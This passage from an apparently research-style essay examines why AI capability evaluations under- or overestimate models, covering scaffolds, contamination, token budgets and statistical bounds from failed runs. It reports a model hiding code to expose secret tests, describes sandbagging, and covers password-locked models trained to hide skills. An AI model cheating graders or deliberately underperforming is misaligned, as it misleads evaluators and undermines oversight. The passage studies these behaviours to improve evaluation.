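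Part of the disagreement between these experiments comes from the tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) calculated how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models. Consistency was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research, but 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, with a wide margin of error. The paper also found that a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising the total, so two scaffolds with equal scores can still leave a gap, as in the example of web and database bugs.

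### Gains from further training

An early experiment compared the gains from a developer's post-training with the gains an evaluator can add afterwards. METR (2024) built agents on successive versions of GPT-4 and ran them on 195 tasks, including programming, web research and estimation. With the simplest scaffold, the version without post-training succeeded on 5% of tasks, and OpenAI's post-training raised this to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and trained a second model to choose among eight candidate actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, an increase that could be due to chance.

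METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the version of GPT-4 without post-training, so part of the 25-point difference may reflect poor elicitation. METR could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it expected that substantial improvement was still possible. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-4 before its post-training would have badly underestimated it.

An evaluator's fine-tuning may also fail to bring out a model's best performance. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that training a model to imitate human demonstrations may fall short if the model would do better with strategies that no human uses.

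### The lag in academic papers

Evaluations can also underestimate AI capabilities by testing an old or weak model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common this is in academic research. They searched OpenAlex, a database of publications, and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. They then had a language model read the titles and abstracts, and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law and education. For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time. They measured strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and puts GPT-5 at 150.

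The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag grew by about 4 points with each year of publication.

The size of the lag depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median lag to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a rating, the median was 3.52. There is a lag under every assumption, but the headline figure could be about three times too high.

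Many papers also did not report settings that affect performance. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether that mode was on. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to them. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested.

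Whether the lag counts as bias depends on the claim. If a paper concludes that "AI" cannot diagnose a disease, the claim covers every model available at the time, and one old model is a very small part of that. If the paper only claims that GPT-4o mini cannot do it, better models are irrelevant. A paper that doesn't report the reasoning mode may still have had it on.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any evaluations, and they say the audit cannot show whether a particular result is wrong. They expected papers with negative conclusions to lag further behind than papers with positive ones, but found no difference. The audit is therefore good evidence that published evaluations search only a small part of what is available, but weak evidence of how many points this takes off their scores.

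### Has training closed the gap?

Much of elicitation used to be getting models to do sensible things they didn't do by default, such as reasoning before answering. Developers now train models to do these things. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks with checkable answers, and training makes whatever led to success more likely. This is already a far larger search for good ways of working than any evaluator could carry out. So a simple scaffold should get close to the maximum on tasks like those in training, at least if the budget is similar.

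Several of the results above fit this view, including the small gain for o3 Mini and METR's failure to improve on its own scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compiles scores that also fit it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The narrower range is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only three scaffolds and mixes two models.

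Starace's experiment on GAIA points the other way. The difference between scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22 for the weaker Sonnet 4.6, although Starace had predicted, before collecting any data, that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. The difference was only 6 points for GPT-5.5, so it didn't consistently grow with model strength either. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money. That removes some of what reinforcement learning is supposed to have taught, so the result is weak evidence of how sensitive the same models are to scaffolds in normal use.

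The gap has probably shrunk for programming, mathematics and other work that software can check. There is less reason to think it has shrunk for tasks like running a shop, where success is harder to check and developers have probably trained models less. Evaluators could use a model's performance on well-trained tasks to estimate roughly what better elicitation might achieve on other tasks, but nobody knows how reliable such estimates are. Larger token budgets can also raise scores even when the scaffold makes no difference. Comparing existing scaffolds doesn't measure how much a better future one would add.

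### Errors that raise scores

The weak premise is that nothing else pushes the score up by as much. The winner's curse, a well-known upward error, comes from reporting the highest of several noisy scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that it adds more than one point to the leading score on 7 of 14 benchmarks. But u can be large even if an evaluator tests only one configuration and reports the score whatever it is.

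Contamination occurs when test questions, or close paraphrases of them, are in a model's training data. The model can then recall answers that it could not have worked out. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) deliberately trained versions of BART, a small and old language model, on public test sets. One version scored 98% on MMLU, compared with 80.9% for the best model on the HELM leaderboard. On LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, the trained versions scored about 99%, against 75.7% for the best ordinary model. Accidental leaks presumably raise scores much less, but even a small effect could outweigh the 2.3 points that better prompts added for o3 Mini.

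Agents can also cheat the grader. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) when METR counted cheating runs as failures, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of the model's capability, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

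Cheating doesn't show that a model can do the task, so counting it as success can make the score too high. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can make the score too low.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined five cases in which an agent's scores were available both with and without a shortcut. The shortcuts added between 0.447 and 1.00 to the score, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the mildest case, agents working on science questions could find the paper behind the question, and their score fell by 0.447 without access to it. All five cases had a confirmed shortcut, so they show how large the inflation can be, not how large it usually is.

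This problem may get worse as models improve. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns that stronger agents may exploit weaknesses that were harmless when the benchmark was new. If so, u rises with capability, while reinforcement learning may be reducing g. An evaluation that underestimated 2024 models could then overestimate 2026 models, even with the same tasks and grader.

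Guessing produces a more predictable error. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4.

If k, the share of questions the model can answer without guessing, is 40%, the score is 55%, which is 15 points too high. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical multiple-choice tests, where always guessing raises accuracy but would harm patients if a model did it in a clinic.

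Finally, the test may be easier than the work it is meant to represent. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR describes them as much "cleaner" than most paid work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. The human times may also make models look better than they are. They come from skilled contractors who are new to each project, so a task that took them two hours might take an experienced employee much less. These differences lead to error only if a claim goes beyond METR's tasks, such as when somebody reads a two-hour time horizon as the ability to do two hours of an employee's job.

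### Weighing the two sides

Some errors can make scores either too high or too low. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, tested for bias from the wording of benchmark questions. They gave seven small open models eight sets of questions in the original wording and in many paraphrases, and treated the average score over paraphrases as the true score. In 38 of the 56 combinations, the score on the original wording differed systematically from that average, by as much as 15 points in either direction. The direction followed no pattern. On a rhyming task, for example, the original wording underestimated one Llama model and overestimated one Qwen model. Scores for a larger model, GPT-4.1 mini, were off by up to 8 points.

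Adding more questions doesn't remove this error, because a benchmark's writers tend to phrase all its questions similarly. The error is relative to an average, so Jo and Wilson's results don't refute the argument that scores underestimate the maximum. But they do show that someone who wants to know how a model handles ordinary questions has no reason to assume the published score is too low.

Grading mistakes can also lower scores. In METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex, the scoring software rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and METR later rescored them. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave agents a different version of a program than the grader used, and 13 runs failed because the grader crashed.

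Kapoor and colleagues list reasons why benchmarks can either overestimate or underestimate capability. Benchmarks can overestimate it because developers can optimise for any task precise enough to score automatically, and because such tasks leave out the complications of real work. They can underestimate it because thorough elicitation costs too much to repeat over hundreds of tasks, and because nobody helps an agent past a CAPTCHA or a broken website. Kapoor and colleagues add that benchmarks report average performance, while early warning of a new capability requires measuring the best performance.

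Their remedy is to supplement benchmarks with a few long real-world tasks, where people may step in and researchers read the logs closely. In their first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention because it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The experiment cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on developing the app, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

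An automatic benchmark might have recorded this run as a failure, which would have hidden almost everything the agent could do. But losing track of credentials is a real weakness, and the intervention removed it from the result. A single success is also weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend documenting every intervention and reporting success rates relative to cost where possible.

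So whether a score is too low or too high depends on the evaluation. A score is likely to be too low if the tasks are new and private, someone has checked the runs for cheating, and the evaluator put little work into the scaffold. It is much less clear that the score is too low for a reasoning model on an old public multiple-choice test, where better prompts may add only two or three points and both contamination and guessing raise the score. For an agent whose runs nobody has read, either the upward or the downward error could be the larger one.

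The two errors can also offset each other, so a flawed evaluation can produce a score close to the target. With 12 points of cheating and a 20-point elicitation gap, the bug-fixing team's expected score was 62%, only 8 points below the target. If the team repairs its tests so that cheating no longer works, the expected score falls to 50% and the bias grows to −20 points. The repair is still worthwhile because the team could not have known whether 62% was too high or too low. Once nothing inflates the result, the team can treat the score as a lower bound, apart from noise.

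## How much a fixed compute budget hides

Researchers have measured the effect of the token budget better than that of any other factor that can hold a score down. An evaluator can raise the budget while holding everything else fixed and count how many failures turn into successes.

### Stopped runs as censored data

Suppose a medical trial ends after five years and one patient is still alive. Statisticians call that patient's survival time censored, because they know only that it is longer than five years. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats unfinished agent runs the same way. Let T be the amount of work an agent needs to finish a task, and C the point at which the evaluator stops it. If T is at most C, the evaluator observes T. Otherwise, the evaluator learns only that T is greater than C.

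Most capability evaluations record a stopped run as a failure, as if the agent could never have finished. With a token budget B, the expected score is the chance that T is at most B. The loss compared with a larger budget B* is

score at B* − score at B = chance that B < T ≤ B*.

Suppose 20 of the bug-fixing team's 50 failed runs hit the limit of one million tokens. The limit lowers the measured success rate by 8 percentage points if eight of those runs would have succeeded within ten million tokens, but it has no effect on the rate if all 20 were repeating the same mistake.

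The number of stopped runs doesn't show which of these is true. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent limited to 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs on tasks that involved building a simulation, and runs used up the budget before the agent had written anything. With twice the budget, it passed 32 of 62. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its limit on about 81% of the Cybench hacking exercises it failed. Simulations of larger budgets barely raised its success rate. Many stopped runs are a reason to try a larger budget, but they don't show how much the current budget lowers the measured success rate.

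A fixed budget tends to stop long tasks first. *More compute, more capability*, a research summary from the AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled human would take. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the tokens grew roughly as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Token use rises faster under this rule than the exponents allow, so neither is precise.

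No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's hacking exercises rated at eight hours or more, on every run, within 2.5 million tokens.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents' token use varied widely between runs on the same task, and that higher token use was not associated with more success. A tight token limit could still lower scores, because the long runs include agents that are stuck and keep using tokens. The bias depends on how many runs would succeed if the evaluator allowed more tokens, not on how well the average long run does.

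### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The broadest measurement comes from AISI's June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues. In the main experiment, six models (three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI) attempted 398 tasks from five benchmarks. Each model made five runs per task with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without, nearly 24,000 runs in total. The study also reanalysed earlier AISI data on two sets of hacking tasks, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

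All the models in the main experiment used the same simple ReAct scaffold. A long run would normally overflow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. To prevent this, the scaffold replaced the earlier part of any history longer than 130,000 tokens with a summary written by the model.

McFadyen and colleagues then compared scores at the budgets typical of published evaluations with scores at their own, larger budget limits. The table's last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, because some budgets grew far more than others.

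| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain in points, with spread across models | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
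| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain is small mainly because the budget grew by less than 50%. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget is closer to FrontierMath's, although such a small increase gives only a rough rate. HealthBench is the clearest case where more tokens don't help, since its scores hardly moved with over 600 times the budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for instance by running code. McFadyen and colleagues add that the scaffold or the language model that grades HealthBench may limit the scores.

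The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam vary widely between models, with a spread almost as large as the average gain. FrontierMath also had only 12 problems in this study, so solving one more problem on every run adds 8.3 points. Some of the newer models may have been trained on the problems.

How the failed runs ended gives a rough idea of how much censoring remained. With feedback, 39% of the unsuccessful TerminalBench runs used all 10 million tokens, compared with 14% for FrontierMath, 8% for Humanity's Last Exam and 1% for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the other failures ended when a separate language model judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three or more times. Some of those runs might have recovered if continued, but the token limit was no longer the main thing stopping the agents on the last three benchmarks.

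### The institute's larger figure for software

AISI reports in its summary that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. This is much larger than the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points partly because the summary starts from a much lower budget, and probably also because 25% is a relative increase, such as a rise from 52% to 65%. The summary's figure of 22% for mathematics and academic tasks, including Humanity's Last Exam, is probably relative too, since the average gain on that exam was only 11.9 points even from 64,000 tokens.

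Which starting point is fairer depends on what evaluators usually do, which is hard to establish. TerminalBench limits time instead of tokens, allowing between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task. McFadyen and colleagues found that their own runs had used between 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens by those times, and they measured the gain from the top of that range. But the median time limit is only 15 minutes, so a standard evaluation would stop most tasks much nearer the bottom. The 1.3-point gain therefore probably understates how much the usual TerminalBench limits lower scores.

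SWE-Bench Pro has a similar problem. Its evaluators cap the number of turns (exchanges between the model and its tools) at anywhere from 50 to 250, which is 0.5 million to 16 million tokens. The gain of 0.3 points applies only to evaluators who already allow 250 turns.

Readers of published scores often can't make even this rough conversion. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources, including developers' reports, leaderboards and the papers that introduced the benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 47 gave no time limit.

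### Hacking tasks

The strongest evidence that ordinary budgets are too small comes from hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that agents could solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The tasks were private, and the study had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

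AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested models on simulated network attacks, which take many dependent steps. It reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. An attacker needs no special skill to raise the budget, and doing so isn't very expensive. Runs with a 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

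Software evaluations may be less sensitive to the token budget. METR gave Claude Code a larger budget and found that it made little difference. AISI cites METR's results as a reason not to assume that all software tasks behave like hacking tasks.

### What happens to time horizons

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in human working time, so it doesn't say how long the model itself takes or can work alone. To calculate it, an evaluator runs the model on tasks of many lengths and fits an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon at a success rate p is the length at which the curve passes through p. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula

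horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and β describes how steeply success falls with length. If h is two hours and β is 1, the horizon at 80% is 2 × 1/4 hours, or 30 minutes.

A token limit that mostly stops long tasks lowers the success rate on those tasks, which shortens the measured horizon. AISI measured this effect on the 80% horizon in its hacking exercises. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

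With the exponents AISI found, 20 times as many tokens should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long, but both horizons grew only six- or sevenfold. The models presumably also fail long tasks for reasons that more tokens don't fix.

The 14-hour figure is unreliable. It extrapolates beyond AISI's longest exercise, which takes an expert 12 hours, and only six exercises take eight hours or more. For most of the exercises, AISI used experts' estimates of how long a human would take instead of timing anyone. In May 2026, it wrote that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The figure is good evidence that the best models could do nearly everything in the set with a large budget, but it is a poor measure of how long a task they could handle. METR likewise warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

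The budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's report on the findings gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower one. At a 60% steeper rate, the high-budget horizon doubles eight times, growing 256-fold, while the low-budget horizon doubles five times, growing 32-fold. Both trends are based on a handful of models, so neither is reliable for long forecasts.

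### Unequal bias

If a token limit took 10 points off every model's score, comparisons between models would still be correct. The trouble comes when it takes off different amounts. For models A and B,

measured difference = true difference + (bias of A − bias of B).

Suppose a new model could score 70% with a large budget and an old one 50%. If a fixed budget lowers the new model's score by 15 points and the old one's by 5, they score 55% and 45%, and the measured progress falls from 20 points to 10.

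McFadyen and colleagues found on several benchmarks that newer models benefited more from larger budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later models generally kept improving as the budget grew. On the hacking exercises, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens.

A fixed token limit can still matter as models improve. The study measured separately which tasks each model could solve in at least two runs, how reliably it solved them, and how many tokens it used. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in the analysis and were more reliable on five, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four. Progress therefore came more from solving harder tasks than from using fewer tokens on the same tasks, and a limit is likely to cut off attempts at the harder ones. However, AISI says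 newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports partly different results. It found that performance eventually levelled off for models from every period, and that the gain per token showed no consistent trend over time. But it also found that the largest useful budget had grown, which alone is enough to increase the bias. Suppose two models gain 5 points from each tenfold increase in tokens, but one levels off at 10 million tokens and the other at 100 million. A limit of 1 million tokens hides 5 points of the first model's performance and 10 of the second's.

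AISI knew that limiting models to 2.5 million tokens understated what they could do. It kept the limit so that results would be comparable over time and the best models would still fail some tasks. The resulting trend correctly describes what models can achieve with a small, fixed number of tokens, but it misleads anyone who reads it as the trend in what models can do for a well-funded user.

A fixed compute limit is stricter for longer tasks. If every task has the same limit, a task that takes a human ten hours gets one-sixtieth as much compute per hour of human work as one that takes ten minutes. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons the cost of running models is rising: they complete larger tasks, and they use more compute relative to what a human would cost for the same task. An evaluator interested in economic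 value could instead set each task's budget as a fraction of the human cost.

The exact size of these effects for current models is unknown. The newest model in the study dates from April 2026, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes models that have since broken into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run.

### Credit for the best submission

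The study scored runs generously. Agents could submit many answers in one run. On benchmarks with right and wrong answers, the run counted as a success if any answer was correct. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the run received the score of its best answer. If the bug-fixing agent submitted a working fix and then replaced it with a broken one, the run would still count as a success.

A user would benefit from the working fix only if they could recognise it. To check how much this mattered, McFadyen and colleagues rescored the no-feedback runs, counting only the first or last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Scores didn't drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept the correct answer once they had it. The study's conclusions about how extra compute helps stayed the same.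 In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

Under this rule, a run counts as a success from its first correct submission onward, so the measured score can't fall as the budget grows, even if extra tokens lead an agent to abandon a correct answer.

Scoring a model on its best submission is more realistic when the user could tell which submission succeeded. The rule is reasonable for the hacking exercises, where success means obtaining a secret piece of text from the target system, because a real attacker would usually know whether a break-in had worked. It is much less realistic for Humanity's Last Exam, where a user who could recognise the right answer would often not need the model. On that benchmark, the gain from a larger budget was 15.5 points when the agent learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points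 when it didn't. Even the lower figure is based on the best submission.

In the earlier equation, bias = u − g, a larger budget reduces the gap g, but crediting the best submission can increase the upward error u. Allowing more submissions raises scores on its own, so an evaluator who changes the budget and the submission rule together can't tell which one produced the gain. The clearest evidence that the budget itself matters comes from tasks where the agent or its user can check the result.

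### Capability curves

A capability curve shows the score at many budgets, so an evaluator doesn't have to choose one. The same set of runs can supply every point on the curve. Suppose five runs each have a limit of 20 million tokens, and four of them succeed, after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 12 million tokens. The score is 40% at 1 million tokens, 60% at 5 million and 80% at 20 million. McFadyen and colleagues calculated their curves this way, by recording when each run first reached its best score.

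*OpenRUA* (2026), in which language models control robots, also uses curves from recorded runs, and points out that they show when runs happened to succeed, not how an agent would do if told to work within each budget. An agent that knew its budget might work differently, as people do when they have a day rather than a week. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) explains that the two results agree only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later.

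An agent with a budget of 20 million tokens may spend the first million exploring. If it knew it had only 1 million, it might work faster and succeed. A success curve based on long runs would then understate performance at small budgets and exaggerate the gain from large ones. METR recommends telling agents their budget but says it is unclear how much difference this makes. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, a notice about the budget helped the agent stop in time. The agent also passed all four runs in which the task text gave the old limit but the software allowed twice as much, so the limit stated in the text seemed to matter less.

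The far end of the curve shows whether the budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope there as

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2,

which gives points per tenfold increase. They treated a curve as still rising if the slope was at least 1. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten on the hacking exercises at 50 million. The standard is easy to meet, because a slope of 1 needs a gain of only 0.3 points over the second half of the budget. On TerminalBench, that is about three of a model's 860 runs.

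If the score stops rising as the token budget grows, the cause is also unclear. The model may have reached its limit, the scaffold may have lost track of earlier work, or a time limit may have ended the runs. An evaluator can conclude only that more tokens don't help with this configuration.

If the curve flattens early, METR considers a single score sufficient. If it keeps rising, an evaluator can also report the slope or the cost of reaching a chosen score. AISI and Irregular also suggest plotting the cost per success, which is total spending divided by the number of successes. This cost starts high when the budget is too small for most runs to finish, falls as more succeed, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that won't succeed. An attacker or a business gets the best value at the lowest point. That point usually comes before the score curve flattens, so it isn't an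 estimate of maximum capability.

The main drawback of a capability curve is the compute needed to measure it. Some frontier evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*. If every run stops at 1 million tokens, the data contain no successes beyond that point, so statistical methods for censored data can estimate the rest of the curve only by assuming something about its shape.

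Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, looked for such a shape in individual tasks. The number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale, so its chance of success climbs from low to high over a narrow range of budgets. The overall curve looks smooth because this climb happens at different budgets for different tasks. Jorgensen and colleagues used this pattern to distinguish successive generations of models with only 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so an evaluator who needs to know whether a model can complete a particular long attack still has to do the long runs.

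## What repeated failure shows about a missing capability

If a model fails all of the long runs, it may lack the capability. But a capable model could also have failed because of bad luck or a fault in the setup, or it could have failed on purpose. Bad luck is the easiest of these explanations to rule out.

### The bound after n failures

Let p be the chance that one run of a given configuration succeeds on a given task. If the runs are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, the evaluator rejects any p that would have made n failures in a row less than 5% likely. The largest p that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

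upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. One failed run rules out only success rates above 95%. Ten failed runs rule out rates above 26%, and 256 rule out rates above about 1.2%.

Kim and colleagues relied on the last of these figures when they treated a mathematics question as beyond a model's ability if all 256 runs failed. They would have needed about 3,000 failed runs per question to show with the same confidence that the success rate was below one in a thousand.

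A low success rate doesn't offer much protection against a user who can make thousands of runs. If the true rate is at the upper bound, a user who makes m runs succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.05^(m/n).

In the worst case consistent with 256 failures, a user who makes another 256 runs could therefore still have a 95% chance of at least one success, and a user who makes 2,000 could be almost certain of one. An evaluator who initially considered every success rate equally likely would put the chance of at least one success in the next 256 runs at about 50%.

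Ruling out the worst case takes the evaluator many more runs than the user will make. To be 95% confident that a user with m runs has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, the evaluator needs about 300 × m failures. For a user with 1,000 runs, that is 300,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that released models process billions of requests and can show behaviour that never appeared in a test of a few thousand.

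### Obstacles that every run shares

The bound applies only to the configuration the evaluator ran. If the bug-fixing team's scaffold always cuts off an error message the model needs, 256 failures provide no evidence of how the model would do with a better scaffold.

Let b be the chance that a configuration has a fault that always stops a capable model, and let p be the success rate per run when there is no such fault. A capable model then fails all n runs with probability

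b + (1 − b)(1 − p)^n.

With b = 30% and p = 20%, this is 86% for one run, 38% for ten and just over 30% for a hundred. More runs shrink the second term, which represents bad luck, but don't affect the first.

Only a different configuration can reduce the first term. If two configurations each have a 30% chance of a fault and the faults are independent, the chance that both are faulty is 9%. But configurations often share faults, such as a misleading task description or a short time limit, so ten scaffolds with the same time limit may be little better than one.

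Runs on different test questions can also be less independent than they look. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines tests in which people or programs try to make a model do something harmful. Zero harmful answers to 520 independent prompts would put the rate of harmful answers below 0.57% with 95% confidence. If the 520 prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they carry roughly as much information as 150 independent prompts. When an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the previous one, Kaur counts the whole conversation as one trial.

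### The weight of a null result

The rule for n failures doesn't apply to configurations that nobody tried. For those, the evaluator has to ask how likely the whole search was to find the capability if the model had it.

Kaur's formula does this with two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure produces a success if the model has the capability, and q₀ the chance that it appears to do so if the model lacks it, for instance because of a grading mistake. (Kaur writes about elevated and acceptable risk, but the formula is the same.) When the procedure finds nothing, the odds that the model has the capability change by a factor of

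(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

Take an evaluator who thinks there is a 40% chance that a new model can repair a corrupted database. The procedure covers several prompts and two scaffolds, with many runs of each. It would succeed with 90% of models that have the skill and never with a model that lacks it. If it finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

P(skill, given no success) = (0.4 × 0.1)/(0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1) = 6%.

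If the procedure would succeed with only 20% of the models that have the skill, the same calculation gives 0.32/0.92, or 35%. This evaluator has learned very little, although both evaluators could truthfully report that the model failed every time.

Even when q₁ is high, a null result is weak evidence if q₀ is also high. Kaur compares a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 10% when it is false with one that succeeds 90% and 85% of the time. One null result from the first procedure multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 0.11. Five independent null results from the second multiply them by 0.13, so together they are slightly weaker evidence than the single result from the first.

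Kaur also objects to dismissing null results altogether. With 520 independent prompts, zero harmful answers strongly favor a harmful-answer rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, since they multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.07. They barely distinguish 0.05% from 0.1%, where the factor is 0.77. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and the hard part is finding q₁ and q₀. Kaur's values are illustrative and were not measured on real procedures.

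### Positive controls

An evaluator can estimate q₁ by testing a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Medical laboratories similarly test a sample known to contain the target virus. If the test misses it, a negative result on a patient's sample means little. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

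A few controls give only a rough estimate of q₁. If the procedure succeeds on nine of ten controls, the true q₁ could be as low as 61% at the same 95% standard. In the database example, a q₁ of 61% would leave a 21% chance that the model has the skill, instead of 6%.

The control also has to be about as hard to elicit as the model under test. Success with an older model that readily shows its skill is little evidence that the procedure would work on a new one that needs a different scaffold. Kaur notes that the control will also make the procedure look better than it is if the new model recognises a test and deliberately does worse than it could, which is called sandbagging.

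### Models trained to hide a skill

Researchers can build positive controls for sandbagging by training a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. They can measure the model's true score with the password, then check how much of that score each elicitation technique recovers without it.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) did this with two kinds of lock. Ordinary password-locking trains the model's answers. The second kind adds circuit-breaking, which also changes the model's internal representations when the password is absent, and was meant to be harder to undo. The researchers compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes the values inside the network while it runs.

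On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the skill from both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues found that combining techniques helped, and they recommended fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access it requires.

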